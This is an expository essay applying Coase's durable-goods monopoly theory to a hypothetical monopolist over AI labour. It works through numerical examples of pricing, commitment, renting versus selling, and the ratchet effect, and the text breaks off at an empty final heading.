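# Would a monopolist over general-purpose AI labour be forced to price low?

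## The question and the economics it needs

General-purpose AI labour is work done by AI systems that can perform most tasks a skilled person can. Standard monopoly theory predicts that a single firm controlling all of it would restrict supply and charge a high price. Ronald Coase's *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) gave a reason to doubt this for long-lasting goods. If a monopolist cannot commit to its future prices, buyers wait for the cuts they foresee, and the monopolist ends up charging little more than a competitive price. The question is whether this reasoning, known as the Coase conjecture, would also force a single seller of AI labour to price low. No such seller exists in December 2026, so any answer is conditional on one appearing.

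### How a monopolist sets a price

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price earns more per sale by raising it but loses some sales. The lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* give an example in which each buyer wants one unit, buyers' values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an extra unit costs the firm nothing to supply. At a price p, a share 1 − p of buyers value the good above p and buy it, so the firm earns p(1 − p). Prices of 0.3 and 0.7 both earn 0.21. Profit is highest at a price of 1/2, where half the buyers buy and the firm earns 1/4.

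Those who buy also gain. They value the good at between 1/2 and 1, so their average gain over the price is 1/4, and because they make up half the market, their total gain is 1/8. The other half value the good at 1/4 on average and don't buy it, so trade worth another 1/8 is lost, even though supplying them would cost nothing. Competition would drive the price to zero and give consumers the whole 1/2. Monopoly therefore leaves consumers worse off by 3/8, of which 1/4 goes to the firm and 1/8 is the value of the lost trade.

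Most goods have a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, which for AI labour is mainly the computing power and electricity it uses. In the example, a marginal cost of c moves the monopolist's best price to (1 + c)/2, so a cost of 0.2 gives a price of 0.6. For any pattern of demand, the margin at the best price, as a share of that price, equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises the price by one per cent. If a one per cent rise loses two per cent of sales, the margin is half the price, and if it loses five per cent, the margin is a fifth. A monopolist over AI labour would therefore have the least room to charge above cost in the jobs where buyers could most easily go back to human workers or make do with weaker AI.

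The static monopoly price is the price that earns a monopolist the most when it sells only once or can commit to one price forever. Here it is 1/2. This assumes the firm cannot tell buyers apart. If it knew each buyer's value, it could charge each of them exactly that, sell to everyone, and collect the full 1/2 in revenue.

### Durable goods, commitment and the discount factor

EconPort's *Durable Goods Monopoly*, an online economics handbook, separates flow goods, which perish in use and are bought repeatedly, from durable goods such as cars, houses and land. The difference matters for pricing because the buyer of a durable good leaves the market for some time. Digital products can also be durable in this sense. *The effect of a finite time horizon in the durable good monopoly* (2014) counts well-known sellers of digital goods among its "duropolists", or durable-goods monopolists.

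If the good in the example is durable and the firm charges 1/2, the half of buyers who value it most buy and leave. The remaining buyers all have values below 1/2, and the price that earns the most from them is 1/4. The firm now wants to cut its price, although it would have done better if everyone had believed from the start that it never would. Commitment is the ability to bind oneself now to future prices or quantities that one will later want to change. An announcement that prices will stay high is not commitment if nothing stops the firm from going back on it. Waldman (2003), in *Durable Goods Theory for Real World Markets*, classes Coase's argument under time inconsistency, where the plan that looks best today is one the planner will later want to abandon.

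Whether a buyer waits for the cut depends on patience. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit received next period. The lecture notes give the formula δ = e^(−rΔ), where r is the interest rate and Δ is the time between price changes. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.905 if the firm can change its price once a year, 0.992 if once a month and 0.9997 if once a day. A buyer who values a durable good at 0.8 gains 0.3 by paying 1/2 now. Waiting one period to pay 1/4 gains 0.55, worth 0.55δ today. The buyer therefore waits if δ is above roughly 0.55, which at this interest rate means a wait of up to about six years.

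A company that needs the good to stay in business loses far more than interest if it waits a quarter to buy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which applies Coase's argument to AI chips, treats the discount factor as effectively low while chips are scarce, because delay would hurt buyers too much.

A firm can also rent out a durable good instead of selling it. According to EconPort, a sale transfers all rights to the product, while a renter gets the product's services for a set period and the firm keeps ownership. For AI, it makes sense to define renting broadly, to include leases, monthly subscriptions and charges based on usage.

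### What a buyer of AI labour buys

The two main ingredients of AI labour are a model's weights and the computers that run it. The weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. They do not wear out, and copying them costs next to nothing compared with training them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The computers are scarce and expensive, and they age. According to *Photons = Tokens*, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, brought out new generations in 2022, 2024 and 2026, each with roughly five times the output of the one before. Running a trained model to do work is called inference, and this is what most business customers pay for.

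*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain for AI models. Creators such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models. Inference providers, including the large cloud companies, run them on their own computers, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter pass customers' requests to the providers. A creator that keeps its weights closed still controls access and terms when another company runs its models, as Amazon's and Google's clouds do for Anthropic.

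Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. They charge for the tokens a customer sends, the tokens the model writes, the tokens it uses to reason before answering, and, at a steep discount, stored text that it rereads. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists Anthropic's top model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request with 50,000 tokens of documents and a 5,000-token reply would cost 40 cents for the input and 20 cents for the output. Companies can also buy software by the seat, and many individuals pay a monthly subscription. In each case, the customer uses the model without getting a copy of it. Demirer and colleagues write that firms "rent intelligence on demand", using more or less as their needs change.

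With open-weight models, by contrast, anyone may download the weights and run them, so users have a lasting copy, though they still need computers to run it. Demirer and colleagues count more than 20 competing providers for some of these models. The models are "open" only in a narrow sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

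A firm with a monopoly over AI labour could sell a copy of the weights, which the buyer could use for years, or an hour of inference, which is gone when the hour is up. The copy is clearly a durable good. It is not obvious that the hour is one, and much of the disagreement over Coase's argument is about whether it is.

### The market in December 2026

Several companies sell models close to the best. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, at the same list price per token, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched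 a new version of its index in October, five companies each had a model that led at least one of its nine component tests.

Leadership also changed hands during 2025, when Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point, as Demirer and colleagues report. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured concentration in the inference market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 under monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The market was therefore slightly less concentrated than one with two equal sellers (5,000) at the start, and about as concentrated as one with five (2,000) at the end.

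Open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a proprietary model on public sale had reached each open model's score. By that measure, on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

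Open models seem to lag further behind on harder work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. On Artificial Analysis' index, the gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12 with the October version, which added new and harder tests. On the index's test of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34 per cent and the leader 63. These figures cover only models on public sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer than the public one.

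None of this amounts to a monopoly, because a customer unhappy with one leading seller can go to another or download a model some months older. The monopolist in the question is a firm whose AI can do most skilled work and whose rivals, open and closed, have fallen too far behind to be a real alternative. A growing technical lead, a merger or an exclusive government licence could produce such a firm.

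### Four meanings of "low"

People who agree that a monopolist's price would be low may mean different things by "low". If buyers' values in the example instead run from 0.2 to 1, and supply is still free, the static monopoly price stays at 1/2. At that price, five in eight potential buyers buy, and profit averages about 0.31 across all potential buyers.

"Low" can mean near marginal cost, which would be close to zero. At that price, the monopolist would earn almost nothing and buyers would keep nearly all the gains.

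A low price can also mean one near the lowest value any buyer puts on the good, which here is 0.2. Everyone buys at that price, so no worthwhile trade is lost, but the firm still makes 0.2 on each buyer, which gives it nearly two-thirds of its full monopoly profit. Economists call a market where even the lowest value is above marginal cost the gap case. When values run down to marginal cost, as in the original example, a price near the lowest value is also near cost.

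A much weaker claim is that the price would be below the static monopoly price. A price of 0.45 meets that condition but still leaves almost a third of the buyers without the good.

A price can also be low compared with a human wage, which is the comparison most people outside economics have in mind. Suppose an accountant costs $60 an hour and an AI does the same work with $1 of computing. An AI price of $40 would undercut the accountant and still be forty times the AI's cost. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes two textbook intuitions about the price of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever skilled people do. One is that the price should be high because the work is so valuable, and the other is that it should be low because AGI is a manufactured good that gets cheaper with scale. Under a monopoly, the cost could fall with scale while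 the price stayed near the value of the work.

The human wage that AI is compared with can also change. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopolist whose AI competes with human labour that it can replace, and lets wages respond to the firm's choices. As long as employers use both, an hour's worth of AI work must cost the same as an hour of the human work it replaces, or employers would drop the more expensive one. An AI price below last year's wage may therefore equal this year's wage. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy where AI can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge in the long run to the cost of the computing that would do the same job. A price "cheaper than a person" would then guarantee very little, because human labour would have become cheap as well.

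### The positions

One position, following Coase, is that a monopolist over AI labour would compete with its own later prices, and patient buyers would push its price towards the bottom of the market. The most direct reply is that AI companies rent, and a firm that charges by the token or the month has no reason to cut its price after each round of sales. A related reply is that buyers gain little by waiting if planned obsolescence makes models go out of date quickly or there are too few computers to serve everyone. Others think that a reputation for holding prices, long contracts or bundles with other products could make a commitment to a high price believable. A more radical view is that the firm would use its best AI in its own businesses instead of selling it. Some doubt that the monopoly would ever exist, because rivals and open-weight models would hold the price down first. And some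 who expect a low price think it would not settle much, because one firm could supply AI labour cheaply and still control the systems that provide it.

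## The case that a monopolist ends up competing with itself

### The owner of all the land

Coase imagined a single person who owns all the land in the United States, and opened with the question "At what price will he sell it?" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly*, 2023). Land lasts forever and costs its owner nothing to produce, so the competitive price is the one at which all of it sells. Standard theory predicts that a monopolist would hold some land back and charge more for the rest.

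A VoxEU column written after Coase's death describes what the owner does after that first sale. The unsold land earns nothing, so the owner sells part of it at a somewhat lower price, then cuts the price again to sell more of what is left. An ordinary monopolist hesitates to cut prices because existing customers would pay less too, but the landowner's earlier buyers have already paid and will get nothing back. Buyers who foresee these cuts therefore have little reason to pay the first price.

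*The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990) argues by elimination that someone who owns all the land in a country must sell it at a low price from the start. The owner cannot charge a high price now and a low one later, because buyers would wait for the low one. Nor can the owner charge a high price forever, because after the first sales, cutting the price always brings in more money. Land the owner might sell next year is a substitute for land on sale today, so the owner faces competition even without other landowners.

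Coase thought the price could reach the competitive level "in the twinkling of an eye" (quoted in Orbach, *The Durapolist Puzzle*, 2004). Orbach notes that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had discussed the problem before Coase, by 1923. Coase saw ways for a monopolist to avoid the problem, including leasing the good, making it less durable and offering to buy it back at a set price.

### Two kinds of buyer

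Suppose a quarter of buyers value a durable good at 100 and the rest value it at 20. Each wants one unit, supplying it costs nothing, and δ is 0.9. A firm that can commit to one price earns most by charging 100. It sells to a quarter of the market and earns an average of 25 per potential buyer, compared with 20 if it sold to everyone at 20.

If the firm can't commit to its future price, it can't sell at 100. Once the high-value buyers have bought, it can earn more only by cutting its price to 20. A high-value buyer who waits for that cut gains 80 one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 today. Buying now must leave the buyer at least as well off, so the most the buyer will pay is 100 − 72 = 28. The firm therefore charges 28 in the first period, earning 0.25 × 28 = 7, and 20 in the second, earning 0.75 × 20 = 15. The second amount is worth 13.5 today, so the total is 20.5.

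The firm would earn less by opening at 35 than by opening at 28. If all the high-value buyers paid 35, only low-value buyers would be left and the next price would be 20, so each high-value buyer would have done better to wait. Some of them must therefore wait, enough that the firm would still rather charge 28 than 20 in the next round. With these numbers, at least three-quarters of them have to wait. The firm could then sell to only a quarter of the high-value buyers at 35, and its total profit would be about 19.

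Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, work through a similar market in which half the buyers value the good at 3 and half at 1, with δ equal to 1/2. They show that the only equilibrium sequence of prices is for the firm to charge 2 and then 1.

In the example with values of 100 and 20, the opening price is 100 − 80δ and profit is 25 − 5δ. Both fall to 20 as δ approaches 1. The firm loses only a fifth of its profit, while the high-value buyers, who gained nothing when the firm could commit, each gain 80. Most of their gain comes from new sales to the low-value buyers, who gain nothing themselves because they pay exactly what the good is worth to them.

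### Many kinds of buyer and no last round

The ability to change prices quickly can hurt a monopolist. Gul and colleagues describe a supplier of mineral water who stands at a spring, can pump any amount at no cost, and can change the price at will. This seller might hope to serve every buyer within a few minutes, starting with those who value the water most and charging each one nearly what the water is worth to them. But the faster the price falls, the less time those first buyers have to wait for a low price, and the less reason they have to pay a high one.

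We can see which effect wins in the earlier market, where buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, supply is free, and the static monopoly price is 1/2. The firm now sets a new price every period, forever. Stokey solved this case for a firm that chooses how much to sell, and Gul and colleagues showed that the same solution holds when the firm chooses prices.

Once everyone with a value above v has bought, the remaining values are spread evenly from 0 to v, so the market is a smaller version of the original. The solution therefore assumes that the firm always charges the same fraction a of the highest value left, so its price is av. Its future profit is then bv² for some number b, because the price and the number of buyers are both proportional to v.

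In each round there is a buyer, with value w, who is indifferent between buying and waiting. After the round, w is the highest value left, so the next price will be aw. If today's price is p, indifference means that

w − p = δ(w − aw), so p = mw, where m = 1 − δ + δa.

The number m is the largest share of the good's value that a buyer will pay.

The firm's choice of price amounts to a choice of w. It sells to v − w buyers at a price of mw, and next period it has a market worth bw². It therefore picks the w that maximises

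mw(v − w) + δbw²,

which requires m(v − 2w) + 2δbw = 0.

A shortcut for finding b is to imagine adding a few buyers at the very top of the market. The firm would sell to each of them at today's price, av. Profit, bv², grows at the rate 2bv as v rises, so 2bv = av and b = a/2. In the opening market v is 1, so profit is half the opening price.

Now let k = w/v, the share of the remaining buyers who are still waiting after a round. Today's price is both av and mw, so a = mk and b = mk/2. Putting this into the firm's condition and dividing by m and v leaves

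1 − 2k + δk² = 0.

Write s for √(1 − δ). The solution between 0 and 1 is k = (1 − s)/δ, which simplifies to 1/(1 + s) because δ = (1 − s)(1 + s). Substituting back gives m = s and

opening price = s/(1 + s), profit = s/(2(1 + s)).

When δ is 0, buyers put no value on the future and s is 1, so the price is 1/2 and profit is 1/4, as under static monopoly. When δ is 0.99, s is 0.1, so the opening price is about 0.091 and profit is about 0.045. Buyers' total gain is then about 0.43 out of a possible 0.5, up from 0.125 at the static monopoly price.

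At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the result depends on how often the firm can change its price:

| Price changes | Opening price | Profit | Time until half the buyers have bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (full commitment) | 0.5 | 0.25 | Immediately; the rest never buy |
| Once a year | 0.236 | 0.118 | 2 years |
| Once a month | 0.083 | 0.042 | 7 months |
| Once a day | 0.016 | 0.008 | 6 weeks |

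A firm that can revise its price once a year keeps almost half of its monopoly profit, and one that can revise it daily keeps about 3 per cent. Because s is a square root, the price falls fairly slowly as the periods get shorter. Once the periods are short, cutting their length to a quarter roughly halves the opening price.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes this monopoly in a chapter on learning in games. A computer can also solve it by working backwards from a last round. With 200 rounds and δ at 0.99, this gives an opening price of about 0.115 and a profit of about 0.058. Both are somewhat higher than with no last round, because buyers in the last round have no later price cut to wait for.

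### What economists have proved

*Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) credits the first formal proofs of Coase's claim to Jeremy Bulow, in 1982, and Nancy Stokey. Stokey had already shown in 1979 that a firm able to commit to its future prices would do best to charge the static monopoly price in every period. A firm that cuts its prices over time therefore earns less than it could by committing to that price.

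Stokey later found the equilibrium for evenly spread values that the formulas above describe. According to the VoxEU column, Coase's conclusion holds exactly only when the seller can adjust continuously, and approximately when there is a short delay between price changes. Bulow's simpler model has two periods, which is enough to show the problem but not how large the losses can be, because the big losses come when the firm has many chances to cut its price. With evenly spread values and δ at 0.9, a firm with two rounds of sales opens at about 0.465 and earns about 0.233, which is 93 per cent of the static monopoly profit.

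Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole (1985) studied the gap case, where even the lowest buyer's value is above marginal cost. Both they and Gul and colleagues found that such a market has only one equilibrium, except at coincidental parameter values. In that equilibrium, prices fall from round to round, and everyone has bought after a finite number of rounds. As the time between rounds shrinks, the opening price approaches the lowest value any buyer puts on the good.

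The price stops falling at the lowest value any buyer places on the good, rather than at marginal cost, because the last buyers have nothing better to wait for. If the low-value buyers in the earlier example, who value the good at 20, expected a price of 15 next period, waiting would give them a gain of 5, worth 4.5 today. They would therefore accept any price below 15.5 now. The firm could charge 15.4 and still sell to everyone, so it would have no reason to charge 15. The same reasoning rules out every price below 20. Gul and colleagues use this argument to prove that the firm never charges less than the lowest value.

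The market also closes quickly. Once only a few high-value buyers are left, the firm earns more by cutting its price to sell to everyone at once than by delaying sales to the rest to keep the price high for those few. Buyers can work backwards from that final price, and if rounds are short, they never have to wait long for it. The firm's loss depends on the lowest value any buyer places on the good. In the example, that value was 20, and profit fell from 25 to 20. If it had been 2, profit would have fallen to about 2.

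In the no-gap case, some buyers value the good at barely more than it costs to supply, so the monopolist always has someone left to sell to. Gul and colleagues proved that in this case the opening price approaches marginal cost as δ approaches 1, whatever the pattern of demand, provided that buyers respond only to the current price and not to past prices. Every buyer then keeps almost all of the difference between what the good is worth to them and what it costs to supply. If buyers also respond to past prices, other equilibria with much higher profits are possible.

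Gul and colleagues consider the no-gap case the more relevant one. A firm never sells to people who value its product below cost, so its lowest-value buyer is normally someone who values the product at barely more than cost. The same is probably true of AI labour, since some tasks will be worth barely more than the cost of the computing they use. If so, the conjecture suggests a price near marginal cost.

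### What the argument assumes

The proofs rely on many assumptions. If some of them fail slightly, the result changes little. For example, the table shows that the firm's profit rises gradually as it changes prices less often. If others fail, the result can reverse.

- There is one seller, and no rival ever enters. Oddly, a few rivals could make prices higher. Wiley and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Faruk Gul which found that several sellers of a durable good can sustain higher prices and total profits than a single seller can.
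- The good lasts forever, its quality stays the same, and buyers' values do not change.
- Buyers leave the market once they have bought, and no new buyers arrive. Gul and colleagues call the absence of new demand central to their analysis. A buyer may want several units, in which case each unit counts separately in the demand for the good.
- The firm sells the good and does not rent it out.
- No contract, guarantee or concern for its reputation stops the firm from cutting its price.
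- The firm can change its price often and at no cost. Orbach thinks this unrealistic for many goods, because it takes time to spread news of a new price and complete the sales.
- An extra unit costs the same however fast the firm sells. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, shows that if marginal cost rises with the rate of production, the firm sells more slowly and the market is no longer efficient, although total output eventually reaches the efficient level.
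- Everyone who buys in the same round pays the same price. The firm knows how values vary across the market but can't tell which buyer has which value.
- Buyers correctly foresee future prices, and all of them are equally patient. Gul and colleagues say that the firm's own patience could differ from the buyers' without much effect, but that their methods do not cover buyers who differ from one another.
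- There are so many buyers that no single purchase affects later prices.
- Trading can go on forever.
- In the no-gap case, buyers ignore the history of prices.

The assumption about the number of buyers matters. *The effect of a finite time horizon in the durable good monopoly* describes a 1989 result by Mark Bagnoli and colleagues for a market with a limited number of buyers whose values the firm knows. In each round the firm charges the highest value that any remaining buyer places on the good, and it lowers the price only after that buyer has bought, so the buyer gains nothing by waiting. If everyone is patient enough, this is an equilibrium, and the firm collects the full value of the good from every buyer. Bagnoli and colleagues named the strategy Pacman, because the firm eats its way down the demand curve.

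A deadline can also restore much of the firm's profit. The same paper cites work by Werner Güth and Klaus Ritzberger on a market with very many buyers whose values are evenly spread. If trading must stop on a fixed date, there is an equilibrium in which the firm's profit approaches the static monopoly profit, discounted from the deadline to the present, as price changes become more frequent. With a deadline one year away and 10 per cent interest, the firm would keep about 90 per cent of its monopoly profit. But a seller can usually extend its own deadline, and buyers who expect it to do so will keep waiting.

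### The case for AI

Soren Larson's essay *The Coase Conjecture in AI Inference Markets* (March 2026) applies the idea to selling AI work. *Frontier AI Economics*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, recommended the essay to readers interested in what would happen if one developer, such as Anthropic, became a monopoly, and how the rest of the industry would respond.

The argument is easiest to apply if the monopolist sells permanent licences to run its model. Suppose the most eager customer would gain $10 million from a licence, after paying for computing, and other customers' gains run evenly down to zero. A seller that could commit to a single price would charge $5 million. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, a seller that could revise its price every month would open at about $835,000. The most eager customer would refuse to pay more than about $910,000, even if no other AI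 on the market could do the work.

An AI company can post a new price per token in minutes, whereas the owner of all the land would need agents, surveys and contracts to sell it off quickly. On Coase's reasoning, this flexibility would make it harder for the company to convince customers that today's price will last. *Up the Stack*, an essay on competition between AI companies, lists freely adjustable prices among the features that make it hard for them to earn high margins.

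The cost structure also makes price cuts tempting. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, treats inference in principle as a marginal cost and training as a fixed cost. The training bill is the same whatever the company charges, so any new customer who pays more than the cost of inference adds to profit. Evans cites widely reported gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent on inference, so a company could cut its price by that much and still cover the cost of running the model. A monopolist charging a higher price would have more room to cut.

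Waiting would also be tolerable for many customers. A company that already employs accountants or programmers can keep them for another quarter while it waits for a lower AI price. It loses that quarter's savings, but its work still gets done.

The argument extends from licences to ordinary inference only if something about the customer's purchase lasts. The best candidate is the decision to adopt AI. A company that hands a department's work to AI may have to reorganise its staff, software and procedures, and is unlikely to reverse those changes soon. Once the most eager companies have switched, the seller can grow only by winning over those that still find human workers cheaper, which may require a lower price. Companies that foresee such offers have a reason to delay. But the argument works only if the seller can give newcomers a better deal than existing customers. If everyone pays the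 same price per token, a cut to attract new customers also reduces what the seller earns from existing ones.

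## The case that renting keeps the price high

### Why a landlord would not cut the price

A firm that charges everyone the same price per token is in much the same position as a landlord. Suppose again that customers' values run evenly from 0 to 1 and supply is free, but each customer now pays for one period's use at a time. At a price of 1/2, half the customers rent and the firm earns 0.25 per period. If it cut the price to 0.4, it would gain 0.04 from another tenth of the market, but lose 0.05 because the existing customers, who make up half the market, would each pay 0.1 less. The cut would also reduce its earnings next period, because the high-value customers never leave the market.

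Coase's landowner did not face this loss because he sold his land. Waldman (2004) explains in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* that new sales lower the value of units already in use, but a seller ignores this because other people own those units. A firm that rents out its units still owns them, so it bears the loss.

Customers can work this out too, so they don't expect a price cut, and they would lose a period's use by waiting for one. The landlord therefore keeps the whole static monopoly profit without promising anything about future prices, however often it can change its price. With 10 per cent interest and monthly price changes, a seller in this market earned 0.042, while a landlord renting out the same good would earn 0.25.

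At 10 per cent interest, the permanent licence worth $10 million to its most eager customer is worth about $1 million a year to that customer. A monopolist that rented out access instead could charge $500,000 a year indefinitely. That income is worth about $5 million per customer, or about six times the opening price of a seller of permanent licences that revises its price every month.

### Bulow's comparison of renting and selling

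*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow 1982) compares renting with selling in a two-period market, and the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* work through the example. The good lasts for both periods and is then worthless. It costs nothing to make, and customers' values for one period's use are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For simplicity, suppose nobody discounts the future (δ = 1). A firm that rents charges 1/2 in each period and earns 0.25 each time, or 0.5 in total.

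Now suppose the firm sells, and a share q of customers buy in the first period. The remaining customers value a period's use at up to 1 − q, so the firm's best price in the second period is half of that, (1 − q)/2. The least eager first-period buyer gets two periods' use, worth 2(1 − q), but could gain (1 − q)/2 by waiting. That buyer will therefore pay at most 1.5(1 − q). The firm chooses q to maximise its income from both periods,

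1.5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/4,

and the answer is q = 0.4. It sells to 0.4 of the market at a price of 0.9, then to another 0.3 at a price of 0.3, and earns 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. If it could promise never to cut its price, it would sell to half the market at a price of 1 and earn 0.5, the same as by renting.

Selling therefore reduces the firm's profit by a tenth and raises customers' total gain from 0.25 to 0.325. However, fewer customers have the good in the first period (0.4 of the market instead of 0.5), because some are waiting for the price cut.

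That delay is one reason forcing a monopolist to sell, as courts did with IBM and Xerox, may not help. Malueg and Solow (1989) found in *A Note on Welfare in the Durable-Goods Monopoly* that such a rule can raise or lower total welfare, depending on the pattern of demand. In some markets, renting is better for both the firm and its customers.

### AI labour as something already rented

If AI companies already rent out their AI's labour, Coase's argument may not apply. A customer who pays for tokens in January has to pay again in February, at February's price. Customers may keep what the AI makes for them, such as software, but they have to buy more tokens for the next piece of work.

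Renting also seems easier for an AI company than for most owners of durable goods. Desai, Koenigsberg and Purohit list the usual drawbacks: renters may abuse the product, the firm has to find a new user each time a unit comes back, and writing contracts with individual customers costs money. A customer can't wear out a model through careless use. When one customer's request ends, the same computer can start on another's, and standard terms can cover millions of accounts.

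On this view, a monopolist over AI labour would keep charging the static monopoly price, even though it could change the price within minutes.

### Customers who hide what they would pay

The main reply is Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), which shows that renting protects the firm's profit only if the firm can commit to future prices or cannot recognise its customers. If it recognises them and can't commit, a customer who pays a high price today gives the firm a reason to charge them a high price tomorrow. Customers are therefore reluctant to reveal that they would pay a high price, which economists call the ratchet effect.

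In the earlier market, a quarter of customers have a value of 100 and the rest 20, with δ at 0.9. Here those values are for one period's use, and there are two periods. If customers are anonymous, the firm charges 100 in both periods. It earns 25 in each, and the second 25 is worth 22.5 today, so the total is 47.5. Committing to its prices in advance would not earn it more.

Suppose instead that the firm remembers who rented. A customer who pays more than 20 in the first period must have a value of 100, so the firm will charge that customer 100 in the second period, and the customer will gain nothing from renting again. A high-value customer who refuses to rent in the first period looks like a low-value one and pays 20 in the second, for a gain of 80, worth 72 today. To get this customer to rent in the first period, the firm must offer a gain of at least 72, so it can charge no more than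 28. It earns 0.25 × 28 = 7 in the first period. In the second, it charges 100 to the customers who rented and 20 to the others, which brings in 40, worth 36 today, for a total of 43 over the two periods.

Selling the good also earns 43. A high-value buyer values two periods' use at 190 but could gain 72 by waiting for a price of 20, so the firm can charge 118 in the first period. A quarter of the market pays that price, which brings in 29.5, and the rest pay 20 a period later, which brings in 13.5 after discounting.

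With a third period, renting to customers the firm recognises becomes worse than selling. A high-value customer who reveals that value in the first period gives up a gain of 80 in each of the next two periods, worth 136.8 today. Free use in the first period is worth only 100 to that customer, so the firm would have to pay the customer 36.8 to rent. Low-value customers would take the money too, so the firm would learn nothing. It does better to charge everyone 20 in the first period and wait until the second to learn which customers have high values.

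The lecture notes *DG monopoly with Fixed Types* show that this happens whenever δ(1 + δ) is greater than 1, or δ is above about 0.62. At 10 per cent interest, any firm that reviews its prices at least every four years meets that condition.

Over a long relationship, the high-value customer has even more to lose. *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) restates Hart and Tirole's result that, in this case, the firm charges the low value until close to the end if δ is above 1/2. With δ at 0.9 and no foreseeable end, a high-value customer who paid more than 20 would gain less than 80 today and lose future gains worth about 720.

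Profit per potential customer in the example depends on how long the relationship lasts:

| | Two periods | Three periods | Very many periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting to anonymous customers, or with commitment | 47.5 | 67.75 | 250 |
| Selling without commitment | 43 | 59.2 | 205 |
| Renting to recognised customers without commitment | 43 | 58.7 | 200 |

The last two rows differ only slightly, and both are well below the first. A landlord that recognises its customers and can't commit ends up charging the lowest value any customer places on the service, much like a seller in the gap case.

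Real customers may be less careful to hide how much they would pay. In a laboratory version of this market, Buehler and colleagues found that 90 per cent of sellers raised the price after a buyer accepted, yet only 39 per cent of high-value buyers turned down offers that would have revealed their value.

### Does an AI provider recognise its customers?

Hart and Tirole's argument depends on whether a customer's past use affects the price that customer pays later. A company that bills by the token knows how much each account uses, but if everyone pays the public list price, heavy use today does not expose a customer to a higher personal price tomorrow. An individual or small business paying the list price therefore seems closer to the anonymous case, even though the company can identify the account.

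A large company that negotiates its own price is closer to the other case. Suppose a bank hands all its back-office work to the AI. The provider can see this from the bank's usage, and when they next negotiate, it will know that the bank would find it hard to leave. The bank may therefore keep some human staff and use less AI than it would like. It could also buy some of its tokens through a marketplace that serves many customers, so the provider can't tell how much of the demand is the bank's.

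Usage is an imperfect guide to value, though. A customer who uses billions of tokens may be doing many tasks that are each worth little. The provider would learn more from raising the price and seeing which customers cut back.

The monopolist's information about its customers also goes out of date. *DG monopoly with Fixed Types* points out that the ratchet effect depends on customers' values staying the same. If each customer's value were drawn afresh every period, paying 100 today would reveal nothing about what the customer would pay tomorrow, and renting would earn the full 47.5 again. A law firm that pays a high price for the AI because it has one large, urgent case reveals little about what it would pay later, whereas a company that uses the AI for its payroll every month reveals much more.

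The firm also has a reason to undercut its own list price. After a first period at 100, the firm in the example knows that everyone who didn't rent has a value of 20. Offering only those customers a price of 20 would bring in another 15 and cost it nothing. But high-value customers who expect such offers have a reason to wait before renting, which brings back the seller's problem. A firm that charges a uniform price therefore avoids the problem only while it can resist giving special discounts, which are hard for other customers to see when they are private.

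Long contracts solve part of the problem. A contract that nobody could ever change would give the firm full commitment and the full monopoly profit. But the two sides can usually replace a contract when both would gain from a new one. Liang's lecture notes, also called *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, summarise Hart and Tirole's finding that renting under long contracts that can be renegotiated earns the firm exactly what it would get by selling without commitment. In the three-period example, profit rises from 58.7 to 59.2, well short of 67.75.

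A long contract lets a high-value customer lock in a price, so the customer no longer has to hide how much it would pay for fear of being charged more later. But the contract does not stop the firm from later offering a better deal to those who refused the first one, since both sides would welcome it. High-value customers can foresee this and will sign early only if the price is low enough. For AI labour, a three-year contract at a fixed price would make it safer for a bank to move its work to the AI, but the bank could still expect a better offer if it waited a year.

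### When the monopolist would prefer to sell

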